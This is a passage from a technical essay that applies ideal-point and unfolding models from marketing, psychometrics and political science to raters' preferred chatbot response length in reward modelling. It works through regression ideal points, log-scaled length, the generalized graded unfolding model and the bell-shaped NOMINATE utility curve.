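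Test conditions can also shift an ideal point, as tasting order did for the beans. People tended to prefer whichever sample they tasted first. A regression intercept can account for a constant advantage like this, but the order also changed the coefficients on salt. For one order, they were 0.771 on salt and −0.102 on salt squared, so the best level was $0.771/(2\times 0.102)=3.78$. For the other, it was 3.05. The order in which raters see two chatbot responses might likewise change the best length, which is worth checking by swapping the responses.

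The formula for $t$ gives an ideal point only if $\beta_2$ is negative. If $\beta_2$ is positive, utility is lowest at $t$, which Cooper and Nakanishi call an anti-ideal point. If $\beta_2$ is close to zero, the estimate of $t$ is unstable. With $\beta_1=0.75$ and $\beta_2=-0.001$, the estimated ideal point is 37,500 words. Changing $\beta_2$ to 0.001 moves the turning point to −37,500 words, although the two models make nearly the same predictions for answers of ordinary length. An estimate of $t$ far outside the data mostly means that the regression found little curvature.

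Length and squared length also tend to rise together, which makes their separate coefficients hard to estimate. Cooper and Nakanishi recommend subtracting the average from each length before squaring. The regression then gives the ideal point relative to that average, so the analyst has to add the average back to get the ideal length.

### More than one attribute

The model adds the utilities of several attributes, and each attribute contributes two columns to the regression. Some attributes can have a best level while others have a U-shaped curve. Cooper and Nakanishi count this flexibility as an advantage, even though utility then no longer represents distance from a single ideal response. Other researchers have built methods that let the user force every curve to have a peak. For a reward model, this constraint is safer when a U-shaped curve would make no sense, as with length, since few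 people who like answers of 100 and 1,000 words dislike everything in between.

With two or more attributes, the midpoint between two responses becomes a boundary that divides the whole space. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) treats each comparison as showing which side of the pair's boundary the ideal point is on, and many comparisons together narrow down its position.

They also mention a special case that matters for neural networks. If all items lie on a sphere around the origin, an ideal-point model can behave like a weighted-sum model, because each response's squared features add up to the same total, so with equal weights the squared terms cancel when two responses are compared. Many systems rescale a network's internal features to lie on such a sphere. Putting an ideal point among these features doesn't add a squared term for length, or for anything else, unless the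 designer supplies it separately.

Adding attributes also makes the model harder to refute. Kamiya and colleagues note that unfolding in $m-1$ or more dimensions allows all $m!$ rankings of $m$ items, so even Coombs's strict rule can fit any ranking of four responses when the responses can be placed freely on three attributes.

### The straight line as a limiting case

When $\beta_2$ is zero, the log-odds are linear in the difference in length. The ideal-point model approaches this case as the ideal point $t$ goes to infinity while $wt$ stays fixed, because $w(a^2-b^2)$ vanishes and the log-odds approach $2wt(a-b)$. Marketing researchers call the linear model the vector model, and DeSarbo and colleagues credit J. Douglas Carroll with showing in 1980 that it is the special case where ideal points "go off to infinity". Carroll thought the vector model was wrong for most attributes, except possibly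 money, happiness and health.

With $2wt$ held at 0.75, the slope of the line in the table, the model gives 800 words a 92% chance of beating 400 if the ideal point is 3,000 words. If the ideal point is 30,000 words, the chance is 95%, which matches the line to the nearest percentage point. So a straight line is a good approximation when everyone's ideal length is far beyond anything a chatbot writes.

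The weight $w$ must shrink as the ideal point moves away. If $w$ stays at 0.25 and the ideal point moves to 3,000 words, the log-odds for 200 words over 100 rise from 0.75 to 14.25, and a mild preference becomes a near certainty. Methods that estimate many ideal points at once can also produce degenerate solutions. *VIPSCAL* (2005) represents some people by ideal points and others by straight lines. This mixture was expected to prevent degenerate solutions, but they still occurred, and the paper concludes that, contrary to common belief, straight lines can't substitute for distant ideal points.

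In a regression on known lengths, the ideal-point model contains the straight-line model as a special case, so a researcher can fit both and test whether the squared term improves the fit by more than chance would. In Cooper and Nakanishi's other example, 143 salaried employees compared nine plans for extra pay, vacation and retirement contributions. The straight-line model explained 83% of the variance, and the ideal-point model explained 88% with three more coefficients. The improvement fell just short of statistical significance, with a test statistic of 3.0 against the usual 5% threshold of about 3.1 for a comparison of this size. Cooper and Nakanishi preferred the straight line, as they had expected to, because any ideal amount of extra pay would be far above what the plans offered.

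### Words or log words

Changing the unit from hundreds of words to single words only changes the size of $w$. Changing from words to the logarithm of words keeps the peak but changes which lengths are equally far from it. A rater with an ideal point of 300 words likes 150 words as much as 450 on a scale of words, but as much as 600 on a logarithmic scale, because 150 is half the ideal length and 600 is double. The midpoint that decides a comparison also changes, from the ordinary average of the two lengths to their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

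The table compares the two scales for the same rater. For the logarithmic model, $w$ is set so that a 200-word response beats a 100-word one as often as before.

| Comparison | Probability, words | Probability, log words |
|---|---|---|
| 200 over 100 | 68% | 68% |
| 400 over 200 | 50% | 51% |
| 600 over 100 | 22% | 63% |
| 800 over 400 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 3,000 over 2,900 | Almost 0% | 47% |

The logarithmic scale gives more believable predictions for very short and very long answers. If length is measured in words, a blank answer is as good as one of 600 words, since each is 300 words from the ideal. On the logarithmic scale, utility falls without limit as an answer's length approaches zero. The choice between 2,900 and 3,000 words is also nearly even, in line with LMSYS's reasoning that a fixed gap matters less between long responses. But the logarithmic scale may penalize long answers too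 little. Extra pages take time to read, so a reader may well mind the step from 400 to 800 words more than this curve predicts.

Both versions have two coefficients, so a researcher can fit each and see which predicts new comparisons better. Pairs for which the two scales predict opposite choices are the most useful, such as 100 words against 600 when the ideal point is 300. The ideal point is closer to 100 on the linear scale, because it is below the pair's midpoint of 350, but closer to 600 on the log scale, because it is above their geometric mean of 245.

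Complete rankings can also help decide whether to measure distance in words or log words. Of the eight single-peaked rankings of 100, 300, 600 and 1,000 words, distance in words rules out 300, 600, 1,000, 100 (from best to worst). Distance in log words allows that ranking for ideal points between about 316 and 424 words, but rules out 600, 300, 100, 1,000, which distance in words allows. If several raters give one of these two rankings and hardly any give the other, that is evidence for the scale that allows the more common ranking.

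### Checking for a peak without choosing a curve

We can test whether utility has a single peak without choosing a scale or a formula. If it does, then among any three lengths the middle one is never the worst. Only 8 of the 24 rankings of four lengths meet this condition, and only 32 of the 720 rankings of six lengths do, so someone who ranks six answers at random will probably fail. Passing rules out dips between peaks, but the peak may still lie at or beyond the longest answer, so a rater who always wants longer answers also passes.

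Economists use a more general method, revealed preference, to test whether any utility function of a given kind could have produced a person's choices. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2026) extends this method to unknown ideal points. The utility function must be concave, which for a single attribute means that each further step away from the peak lowers utility by at least as much as the last.

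Requiring only that utility be concave rules out no dataset, because a completely flat utility is concave and someone who is indifferent between all options could choose anything. Seror therefore adds the condition that utility must rise toward the peak at each choice a person makes. With this condition, some sets of choices fit no ideal point.

Seror tried the method on 469 French respondents, who answered two questions about policy priorities on numerical scales. They answered first freely and then under 19 constraints, each of which forced a trade-off between the two answers. The constraints started from different corners of the scales, so each choice helped narrow down where the respondent's ideal pair of answers could be. For the median respondent, the remaining candidates for the ideal pair covered less than 1% of all possible pairs. On average, a single ideal point could account for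 82% of a respondent's constrained choices.

Using this method for response length would require different data, in which people trade length against another attribute along a continuous range. The concavity requirement also restricts the shape of the curve. Squared distance in words satisfies it everywhere, but squared distance in log words, with an ideal point of 300 words, violates it above about 815 words, where each extra word does less harm than the one before.

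## Modelling ratings of single responses with unfolding models from psychometrics

Many labels in reward learning are ratings of a single response, such as a mark out of five or a thumbs-up. With no second response, there is no midpoint between two responses to show which side the rater's ideal is on. A rater who gives a 400-word answer about bread dough a thumbs-down for its length may have wanted 100 words or 1,600. Questionnaires in which people agree or disagree with one statement at a time have the same ambiguity, and psychologists built unfolding models to deal with it.

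### Two accounts of agreement

Likert's method assumes that agreement rises with whatever the questionnaire measures, while Thurstone's assumes that agreement is highest when a statement is close to the person's own position. *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes* (Merhof and Meiser, 2024) gives an example of each. Likert's assumption fits the statement that protecting the environment is an important issue, since people are more likely to agree the more they care about the environment. Thurstone's fits the statement that current environmental regulations are adequate. People with moderate views tend to agree with it, while people who want stricter or looser rules disagree.

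*Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* describes the two mental processes as clearing a hurdle and finding a match. Questions about AI responses can involve either process. A rater asked whether an answer contains enough detail checks it against a minimum, so more detail shouldn't turn a yes into a no. A rater asked whether the answer is the right length compares it with a preferred length, so the answer can be too short or too long. The wording of the question is therefore evidence about which model to use, before anyone collects data.

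### Four hidden answers

*A General Item Response Theory Model for Unfolding Unidimensional Polytomous Responses* (Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin, 2000) introduced the generalized graded unfolding model, which handles ratings with any number of levels. The simplest case is a yes or no to a statement such as "this response is the right length". Let $\theta$ be the person's position, here the rater's preferred length, let $\delta$ be the item's position, here the length of the response, and let $d=\theta-\delta$. In this case, the model assumes four hidden answers, each with a weight.

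| Hidden answer | Meaning for length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree from below | No, it is too long | $1$ |
| Agree from below | Yes, though slightly long | $e^{\alpha(d-\tau)}$ |
| Agree from above | Yes, though slightly short | $e^{\alpha(2d-\tau)}$ |
| Disagree from above | No, it is too short | $e^{3\alpha d}$ |

"From below" means that the rater's preferred length is below the response's length. The probability of each hidden answer is its weight divided by the sum of all four. An observer sees only yes or no, so the model adds the two kinds of agreement together, and likewise the two kinds of disagreement:

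$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{\alpha(d-\tau)} + e^{\alpha(2d-\tau)}}{1 + e^{\alpha(d-\tau)} + e^{\alpha(2d-\tau)} + e^{3\alpha d}}$$

The threshold $\tau$, which is normally negative, sets how far a response can be from the preferred length before the rater is likely to answer no. At $d=\tau$, the rater is equally likely to answer yes or no from below, and at $d=-\tau$, the rater is equally likely to answer yes or no from above. A more negative $\tau$ makes the peak wider and higher. The discrimination $\alpha$ sets how sharply the answers change with distance.

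The four hidden answers follow an ordinary monotone model. As the preferred length rises, the most likely answer moves down the table from "too long" to "too short". *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) describes the next step as folding, because it brings the two ends of this scale together into one observed answer. The result is symmetric, as a shorter form of the equation shows:

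$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha\tau}\left(e^{\alpha d} + e^{-\alpha d} - 1\right)}$$

The probability of a yes is the same for $d$ and $-d$, so a response that is too long by some distance gets a yes as often as one that is too short by the same distance. With more rating levels, the model folds a longer scale in the same way. A five-point rating has ten hidden answers, two for each point.

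### One response under two models

Alzarouni and De Ayala, in *Assessing Model Fit of the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model*, compare an unfolding item that has $\alpha=0.9$, $\delta=2$ and $\tau=-1.3$ with a two-parameter logistic item, the standard monotone model for yes/no answers:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Its slope $a$ is 1.1 and its location $b$ is 0.5. Their example is a question about abortion, but the same numbers can describe a 400-word answer if we measure length in doublings from 100 words, so that 100 words is 0, 200 is 1 and 400 is 2. The table shows how seven raters would judge whether this answer is the right length.

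| Rater's preferred length | Yes, logistic | Yes, unfolding | No, too long | No, too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 16% | 19% | 81% | <1% |
| 100 words | 37% | 38% | 62% | <1% |
| 200 words | 63% | 63% | 34% | 2% |
| 400 words | 84% | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| 800 words | 94% | 63% | 2% | 34% |
| 1,600 words | 98% | 38% | <1% | 62% |
| 3,200 words | 99% | 19% | <1% | 81% |

The models make nearly the same predictions for raters who prefer 200 words or fewer. As the preferred length rises above 200 words, the logistic model predicts ever more approval, even from raters who want eight times that many. If every rater in a study preferred short answers, the two models would fit the data almost equally well.

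The last two columns contain the information that a yes/no label leaves out. Raters who prefer 100 words and raters who prefer 1,600 both say no 62% of the time, the first group mostly because the answer is too long and the second mostly because it is too short. However many ratings this answer gets, they can't separate the two groups, but a rating of another answer can. Suppose a rater who rejected the 400-word answer is shown a 1,600-word answer with the same $\alpha$ and $\tau$. A rater who prefers 1,600 words is about nine times as likely to approve of the second answer (76%) as one who prefers 100 (8%). Unfolding software combines such evidence across many ratings, but it can't help if each rater gives only one rating and is modelled separately. A label that records the direction, such as "too long", avoids the problem.

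### What changes when the positions are known

An unfolding model of a questionnaire has to estimate the positions of both the people and the statements, so it needs a lot of data. *The Generalized Graded Unfolding Model* (Roberts and colleagues, 1998) estimates from simulations that about 750 respondents are needed to estimate item parameters accurately, and about 20 items with six rating levels each to estimate a person's position accurately. Few chatbot responses get 750 ratings. A response rated on a five-point scale would also need six parameters of its own (a position, a discrimination and four thresholds), according to the parameter count in *Fitting item response unfolding models to Likert-scale data using mirt in R*.

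Reward learning can avoid most of this burden because software can count the words in a response. The measured length, or its logarithm, replaces $\delta$, and all responses can share one discrimination and one set of thresholds. That leaves a preferred length to estimate for each rater, or for each group of raters or type of prompt if there are too few ratings per person.

A reward model also needs the curve for one rater across many responses, whereas psychologists usually plot the curve for one item across many people. In the unfolding model with shared parameters, the two curves have the same shape. A rater who prefers 400 words approves of a 100-word answer 38% of the time, a 400-word answer 76% of the time and a 1,600-word answer 38% of the time. In the logistic model, if each response's location is 1.5 doublings below its length, as in the example, the same rater approves of a 50-word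 answer 99% of the time and a 3,200-word answer 16% of the time, so the shortest answers do best. Reversing the sign of the slope would favour the longest answers instead, and no slope would produce a preference for 400 words.

The log-odds of a yes can serve as the utility of a response's length:

$$u = -\alpha\tau - \ln\left(e^{\alpha d}+e^{-\alpha d}-1\right)$$

Close to the peak, this falls with the square of the distance, as in the ideal-point model for comparisons. Far from the peak, it falls by about $\alpha$ for each further unit of distance, which avoids the near-certain predictions that squared distance gives for pairs of very long answers.

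### Was Thurstone right?

Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 years After Likert*, argue that their field chose the wrong model of how people rate themselves. They hold that people compare a statement with their own position, and they review studies in which ideal-point methods described personality data better. If they are right, adding up ratings can put people in the wrong order, because someone beyond a statement's position gets the same low score as someone who falls short of it.

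Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, in *Issues not to be overlooked in the dominance versus ideal point controversy*, agree that people make some comparison but question what they compare themselves with. For a statement such as "I am organized", they think that people check whether they pass a threshold, in which case the monotone model is correct. They add that only statements about the middle of a scale can distinguish the monotone model from the ideal-point model, and that such statements are hard to write well. For example, a statement about owning a daily organizer but struggling to keep it current confuses anyone who has no organizer, and "My room neatness is about average" requires people to guess how tidy everyone else is.

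This practical objection mostly doesn't apply to response length, since a developer can produce a 300-word answer as easily as a 3,000-word one. It is stronger for an attribute such as caution, because a rater might read a moderately cautious response as careful about some things and careless about others.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's point about scoring does apply to length. Reversing every answer changes how well an ideal-point model fits, whereas in a monotone model it only flips the signs of some parameters. If raters are asked whether a response is a *bad* length, they are most likely to say yes when it is very short or very long, and a curve with one peak can't represent that pattern. An analyst should therefore code the answers so that a high rating means "suitable".

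Spector and Brannick (2010), in *If Thurstone Was Right, What Happens When We Factor Analyze Likert Scales?*, accept that the unfolding model can describe self-ratings better and examine the consequences for factor analysis, which looks for underlying traits in the correlations between ratings. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* cites a 1977 proof by Davison that a closely related method finds two components in ideal-point data when there is only one scale. The review connects this to a dispute of more than 50 years over whether happiness and sadness are opposites or separate traits. People near the middle tend to agree that they are both slightly happy and slightly unhappy, which weakens the negative correlation between the two and makes them look separate. Similarly, a developer who finds separate "thorough" and "concise" factors in ratings of responses may be looking at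 a single length scale on which most raters prefer the middle.

In their reply to critics, *Improving the Measurement of Psychological Variables* (2010), Drasgow and colleagues concede that Likert's method is good enough for straightforward uses. They maintain that the response process matters for harder problems, such as working out how many traits a test measures or choosing each question based on earlier answers. Training a language model on a reward is also a harder problem, because training can move responses well beyond the lengths where the ideal-point and monotone models agree.

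### Fit in real questionnaires

If people usually answered personality questions by judging how closely each statement matched them, unfolding models should fit large personality datasets better than monotone models. *Cumulative vs unfolding IRT models* (Tendeiro and Meijer, 2017) tested this on 27 datasets by comparing the generalized graded unfolding model with the graded response model, a monotone model for ratings with several levels. The largest datasets came from a test of 16 personality factors with 49,159 respondents and a Big Five test with 19,719. Others covered students' ratings of teachers and clinicians' ratings of depression.

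In every group of datasets, the monotone model did better on AIC and BIC, which are measures of fit that penalize extra parameters. A chi-square measure, which compares predicted with observed answers, gave mixed results. The choice of model hardly affected people's scores, and the correlations between the two models' scores were close to 1.

These results are weak evidence about whether people have ideal points, because the questionnaires contained almost no statements that could reveal one. Tendeiro and Meijer counted an item as neutral if its estimated position was within two standard deviations of the average person, and the two largest tests had no such items. They attribute this to test developers' use of Likert's methods, which discard middling statements. They recommend including such statements when building new tests for attitudes or preferences.

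Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Process of Responding to Circumplex Scales of Interpersonal Values Items*, got the opposite result from a questionnaire whose developer had also assumed a monotone process. About 1,890 American students rated the importance of 64 interpersonal experiences, such as feeling connected to others or keeping their guard up, divided equally into eight scales. The unfolding model averaged 2.35 on the chi-square measure and the monotone model 6.37. Lower values are better, and researchers usually accept those below 3.

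Ling and colleagues also report that 61 of the 64 items had single-peaked curves. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the curves come from the fitted unfolding model, which gives every item a peak somewhere. For 43 of the 61 items, the estimated peak was between two and four standard deviations from the average. If the students' positions follow a normal distribution, only about 2% are more than two standard deviations from the average on a given side, so few students' answers could show whether agreement falls past the peak. The other 18 items had peaks closer to the average and are better evidence.

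The choice of model changed which students ranked highest. Across all students, unfolding scores and ordinary averages correlated at between 0.71 and 0.97, depending on the scale. Among the 100 students with the highest unfolding scores, the correlation was 0.03 on the scale for submissive values and −0.17 on the scale for submissive and distant values. The items with peaks near the middle were concentrated in these two scales and one other. In reward learning, the top of the ranking matters most, because training pushes a language model towards whatever scores highest.

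Unfolding scores did not predict the students' personality traits or implicit motives better than simple averages did, although Ling and colleagues had expected them to. Reordering a few extreme people barely changes a correlation over a whole sample, so this result doesn't show that the reordering was wrong. But the only evidence for the unfolding scores is their fit to the questionnaire, and no outside measure supports them.

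### Why good fit does not prove a peak

An unfolding model can fit data that have no peak at all. When a response is far longer than a rater wants, the two answers "from above" have almost no weight, and the formula reduces to

$$P(\text{yes}) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-(\delta+\tau))}}$$

This is a two-parameter logistic item with slope $\alpha$ and location $\delta+\tau$. With $\alpha=1.1$, $\delta=10$ and $\tau=-9.5$, the unfolding model matches the logistic column of the table to the nearest percentage point for all seven raters. Its peak is at 102,400 words, and no rater in the study was near it, so a good fit alone does not show that the study observed a peak.

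Simulation results are consistent with the algebra. Alzarouni and De Ayala quote a 2011 finding by Tay and colleagues that the unfolding model fits data from the two-parameter logistic model "about as well" as that model does on short scales of 15 items, and only slightly worse on long ones. For ratings with several levels, *Can the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model Fit Dominance Responses?* (2025) reports that the unfolding model can produce overlapping response curves when the data come from the generalized partial credit model, the monotone model that Ling and colleagues used.

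Comparing the fit of the two models is more informative than checking one alone, but the result depends on the fit measure. Alzarouni and De Ayala simulated data from known models, with 500 to 3,000 people and 10 to 40 items, and repeated each condition 100 times. With yes/no answers, AIC and BIC were good at identifying data from the unfolding model once there were at least 20 items. With four rating levels, they identified the correct model regardless of the number of items or people. The chi-square measure worked for unfolding data but performed poorly when yes/no data came from monotone models. This weakens the evidence from Ling and colleagues' chi-square comparison (2.35 against 6.37), although their ratings had five levels and the measure performed poorly on simulated yes/no answers.

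An unfolding model may fit clearly better than a monotone model even if raters have no ideal point for the attribute. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give the example of "I enjoy chatting quietly with a friend at a café". Agreement might peak at a moderate level of extraversion, or it might rise steadily with both introversion and warmth. If a test measures only extraversion, the data may not distinguish the two explanations. Likewise, approval could peak at some length because raters want more information and less reading, even if they don't care about the number of words.

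A reward with a peak in length would predict these raters' ratings well on the responses they saw, but it would fail if training changed the relation between length and information. Suppose the language model used to pad its responses to reach 600 words and then learned to fill them with useful material. A reward model that scored information and reading effort separately could reward the improvement, while one with a fixed peak at 300 words would penalize it. This is a reason to include measures of content alongside length when testing for a peak.

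Fitting the wrong model can also affect later conclusions. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* describes a study by Carter and colleagues that tested whether too much conscientiousness harms job performance. With ideal-point scoring, they found a curved relationship for every measure of performance, compared with 37.5% and 75% of the time with monotone scoring. But ideal-point scoring can also create curves from monotone data, so the higher rate may not be more accurate. Simulations by Cao and colleagues suggest that this risk shrinks with samples of around 2,000 people.

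Ratings also depend on raters' habits, since some people favor the middle of a rating scale and others the extremes, whatever the question. For example, a rater who gives 3 out of 5 to answers of every length may prefer middle marks. Merhof and Meiser point out that most ideal-point models ignore these habits, and they propose a model that includes both an ideal point and a preference for certain marks.

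### Choosing between statements

Forced-choice questionnaires avoid some of these habits by asking people which of two statements describes them better, for example one about being relaxed or one about sticking to plans. Even a respondent who tends to agree with everything has to pick one. For decades, the scoring measured each trait only relative to the same person's other traits, so it didn't allow fair comparisons between people. Brown lists at least six item response models that aim to solve this problem.

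Brown and Maydeu-Olivares reject some researchers' belief that forced-choice questionnaires require ideal-point statements. They argue that the rule by which people choose between two statements is separate from how each statement relates to a trait. In a later analysis that supports this, Brown found that monotone and ideal-point statements can both give accurate scores, and that the rules for designing an accurate questionnaire are very similar for both. Usable scores from forced choices are therefore not evidence that the relation between a statement and a trait has a peak.

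One of these models, which Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow published in 2005, connects ratings with comparisons. It treats choosing A over B as saying yes to A and no to B, when the only alternative is the reverse. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities of a yes to each, then

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \log\frac{P_A(1-P_B)}{(1-P_A)P_B} = \log\frac{P_A}{1-P_A}-\log\frac{P_B}{1-P_B}$$

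This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the log-odds of approval as the score. A rater who approves of 400-word answers 76% of the time and of 100-word answers 38% of the time would choose the 400-word answer in 84% of comparisons. A developer with both ratings and comparisons could therefore fit one preferred length to all of them, after checking that the raters answered the same question in both. A comparison of overall quality and a rating of length alone measure different preferences.

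Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also cite a result by Tsai and Böckenholt that seems to rule out finding a peak from comparisons. From choices between pairs of statements, no one can tell whether the statements follow a monotone or an ideal-point model. The squared-distance model shows how this can happen. For statements at positions $a$ and $b$ and a person at $t$, the log-odds of choosing the first are

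$$2w(a-b)\,t - w(a^2-b^2)$$

This is a straight line in $t$. If each statement instead has a monotone utility $\mu+\lambda t$, with its own $\mu$ and $\lambda$, the difference between two utilities is also a straight line in $t$. Setting $\lambda=2wa$ and $\mu=-wa^2$ for a statement at position $a$ reproduces the ideal-point model exactly.

The match requires that each statement can take any $\mu$ and $\lambda$. This is possible with questionnaires because nobody can measure a statement's position directly. With response length, $a$ is a known number of words, and if utility is a straight line in length, $\mu$ and $\lambda$ must both be linear in $a$. They then cannot produce the term $-wa^2$, so comparisons between responses of known length can reveal a curve in utility, which choices between questionnaire statements cannot.

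## What ideal-point estimation in politics adds

Legislators, like people filling in questionnaires, choose between options whose positions nobody can measure directly. Political scientists still assume that each legislator has a most preferred level of policy, or ideal point, and they have estimated these points from recorded votes for about forty years. Their work shows why a model can be both monotone and single-peaked, and their data give some evidence about how utility changes far from an ideal point.

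### Peaked preferences, monotone votes

In the spatial voting model, each legislator has an ideal point $t$ on a scale of policy. Each vote offers a yes position $a$, usually a bill, and a no position $b$, usually the status quo. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume that utility falls with squared distance from the ideal point, add normally distributed noise, and have each legislator vote for the option with the higher utility. As with choices between two questionnaire statements, the difference in utility is a straight line in $t$, so

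$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\left(\frac{2(a-b)\,t-(a^2-b^2)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. For any one vote, the probability of a yes therefore only rises, or only falls, as the legislator's ideal point moves along the scale.

Suppose the status quo is to spend \$1 billion on a program. In the table, utility is minus the squared distance, in billions of dollars, between the legislator's ideal and the amount spent. The noise is logistic, which Clinton and colleagues mention as an alternative. One column varies the legislator's ideal with the bill fixed at \$2 billion, and the other varies the bill with the ideal fixed at \$2 billion.

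| Amount that varies | Chance of yes if this is the legislator's ideal | Chance of yes if this is the bill |
|---|---|---|
| \$0 | 5% | 5% |
| \$1 billion | 27% | 50% |
| \$2 billion | 73% | 73% |
| \$3 billion | 95% | 50% |
| \$4 billion | 99% | 5% |

In this model, a legislator who wants exactly what the bill offers votes for it 73% of the time. A legislator who wants twice as much spending votes for it 99% of the time, because the bill falls short of what they want but the status quo falls much further short. Yet no legislator in the model thinks more spending is always better. The legislator who wants \$2 billion is as likely to reject a \$4 billion bill as a proposal to abolish the program.

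So the same model is monotone in the person's position and single-peaked in the item's attribute. Researchers who call a model monotone often mean only that it is monotone in the person's position, which causes confusion. In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) count every model with a monotone item response function as a dominance model, even one derived from peaked preferences. The formula doesn't show whether a model was derived from peaked preferences either. Clinton and colleagues point out that their model is equivalent to the two-parameter model used in educational testing, where $t$ is a student's ability.

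For a reward model, the important variable is the attribute, because training changes the responses but not the raters. A paper that reports a monotone item response function for choices between two options may still use a utility function that peaks at some length. Checking this requires holding the person fixed and varying the item.

### A choice between two bad options

Squared distance is not the only curve in use. NOMINATE, the method that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced in the 1980s to place members of Congress on a left–right scale, uses a bell-shaped one. For a response of length $x$ and a rater with ideal point $t$, it would be

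$$u(x) = h\,e^{-(x-t)^2/(2s^2)}$$

where $h$ is the height of the bell and $s$ its width. Close to the ideal point, this is almost the same as squared distance with weight $w=h/(2s^2)$. Further away, the bell flattens out, while squared distance gets ever steeper.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with a legislator who wants no new F-22 fighters and has to choose between 998 and 1,000 of them. If utility falls with squared distance, the difference in utility between these options is 17 times the difference between 58 and 60 fighters. With a bell-shaped utility curve, the legislator hardly cares which of the two large numbers wins. Poole and Rosenthal chose the bell curve because they believed that political actors barely notice small departures from their ideal, react sharply to moderate ones and hardly distinguish between options that are very far away. The shape later got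 some independent support from psychologists' experiments on how similar two lights or sounds seem.

The rater from earlier examples wants 300 words and has $w=0.25$, with length measured in hundreds of words. A bell curve with a width of 400 words and a height of 8 has the same curvature at its peak as this rater's curve.

| Comparison | Probability, squared distance | Probability, bell |
|---|---|---|
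| 400 over 500 words | 68% | 67% |
| 900 over 1,000 words | 96% | 70% |
| 1,500 over 2,000 words | Almost 100% | 52% |
| 5,000 over 10,000 words | Almost 100% | 50% |

In the last row, squared distance gives odds of about $10^{782}$ to 1 against the 10,000-word answer, which no amount of data could justify. The bell gives the 10,000-word and 5,000-word answers about equal chances, even though the longer one would take twice as long to read. This rater still cares about length, since the bell gives a 300-word answer a 99.97% chance of beating the 5,000-word one. But a reward with this shape gives a language model almost no extra reward for halving an answer that is far too long.

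Most people who want 300 words would probably lean towards a 5,000-word answer over a 10,000-word one, but they wouldn't be certain to choose it. Two curves from earlier sections predict this. Squared distance in log words, with $w$ again set to match the choice between 100 and 200 words, gives the 5,000-word answer a 96% chance of being chosen. The log-odds of approval from the graded unfolding model, with a discrimination of 0.9 per doubling of length, give it a 71% chance.

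### Which curve fits recorded votes

Carroll and colleagues compared the two political utility curves by fitting a mixture of them, set by a single parameter that runs from 0 (quadratic, or squared distance) to 1 (bell-shaped). They first checked that the method could distinguish the curves, using simulated votes by 100 legislators on 500 bills. The estimated parameter was 0.985 when the simulated legislators had bell-shaped utility and 0.054 when they had quadratic utility.

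Real votes strongly favored the bell. The estimate for the US Senate of 2005–07 was 0.996, even though Carroll and colleagues started the computation at 0 to favor squared distance. Votes in the House of Representatives also clearly favor the bell in every Congress after 1829. Estimates for the US Supreme Court, the European Parliament, the French Fourth Republic and the California legislature all lie between 0.986 and 1.

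The exceptions come mostly from small datasets. The Senate of 1797–99, with 43 members and 194 votes, gave an estimate of 0.215, with a standard deviation of 0.166. An early attempt with nine Supreme Court justices and 213 decisions couldn't distinguish the curves, but a later one with 31 justices and 4,333 decisions did so easily. Distinguishing the curves takes a lot of data when the positions of the options must also be estimated.

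This is good evidence against squared distance for legislators who are far from both options, because squared distance makes their votes much more predictable than they are. It is weaker evidence for the bell-shaped curve. The test allowed only mixtures of the two curves, so it excluded curves that keep falling gently. Carroll and colleagues also caution that the shape they recover depends on assuming that the noise is independent of policy. If legislators far from both options vote on other grounds, such as a deal with a colleague, their votes can look like indifference between the policies.

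The choice of curve mattered much less for the ideal points. In the 2005–07 Senate, estimates from the quadratic model correlated at 0.950 with those from the mixture, and estimates from the bell correlated with them at 0.958. If the same holds for raters, either curve would put them in roughly the right order, from those who want short answers to those who want long ones. The two curves would still give different rewards to very long answers.

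In *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) object to both curves because neither behaves like a distance. On a squared scale, with length in hundreds of words, the steps from 100 to 300 and from 300 to 500 words each count as 4, but the step from 100 to 500 counts as 16. Their alternative uses ordinary distance, and in simulations it separated coalitions of legislators more clearly. The objection matters for mapping how close legislators are to each other, but a reward model needs only utilities, which don't have to add up like distances.

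### When both ends vote no

In early 2019, the House of Representatives voted on a bill to prevent a government shutdown. Republicans voted against it because it contained no money for a border wall. Some of the most liberal Democrats also voted against it, but for the opposite reason, that it didn't cut funding for border detention enough.

A monotone item response function cannot represent a vote that splits the middle from both ends. The best-fitting curve may be nearly flat, so the model treats the vote as almost uninformative about ideology. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery show this with a 2015 Supreme Court case on a Maryland tax. Justices Scalia and Thomas dissented because they thought the constitutional doctrine behind the ruling did not exist. Justices Ginsburg and Kagan also dissented, but they accepted the doctrine and thought the majority applied it too strictly.

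The other failure is misplacing people. Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, known as the Squad, are among the most left-wing members of the House. When Ocasio-Cortez votes with Republicans against a bill that most Democrats support, a monotone model can only count the vote as evidence that she is closer to the Republicans than those Democrats are. After enough such votes, the current version of NOMINATE ranked her as more conservative than about 90% of her party. It also placed the other three on the party's conservative side.

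NOMINATE's bell-shaped utility function bends the item response function but doesn't solve the problem. As a legislator's ideal point moves away from both options, the probability of choosing the nearer one approaches 100% with squared-distance utility but falls back toward 50% with the bell-shaped function. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2021) note in their *Online Appendix* that it can never cross 50%. NOMINATE can therefore predict that far-left legislators will be nearly indifferent to a moderately liberal bill, but not that they will oppose it.

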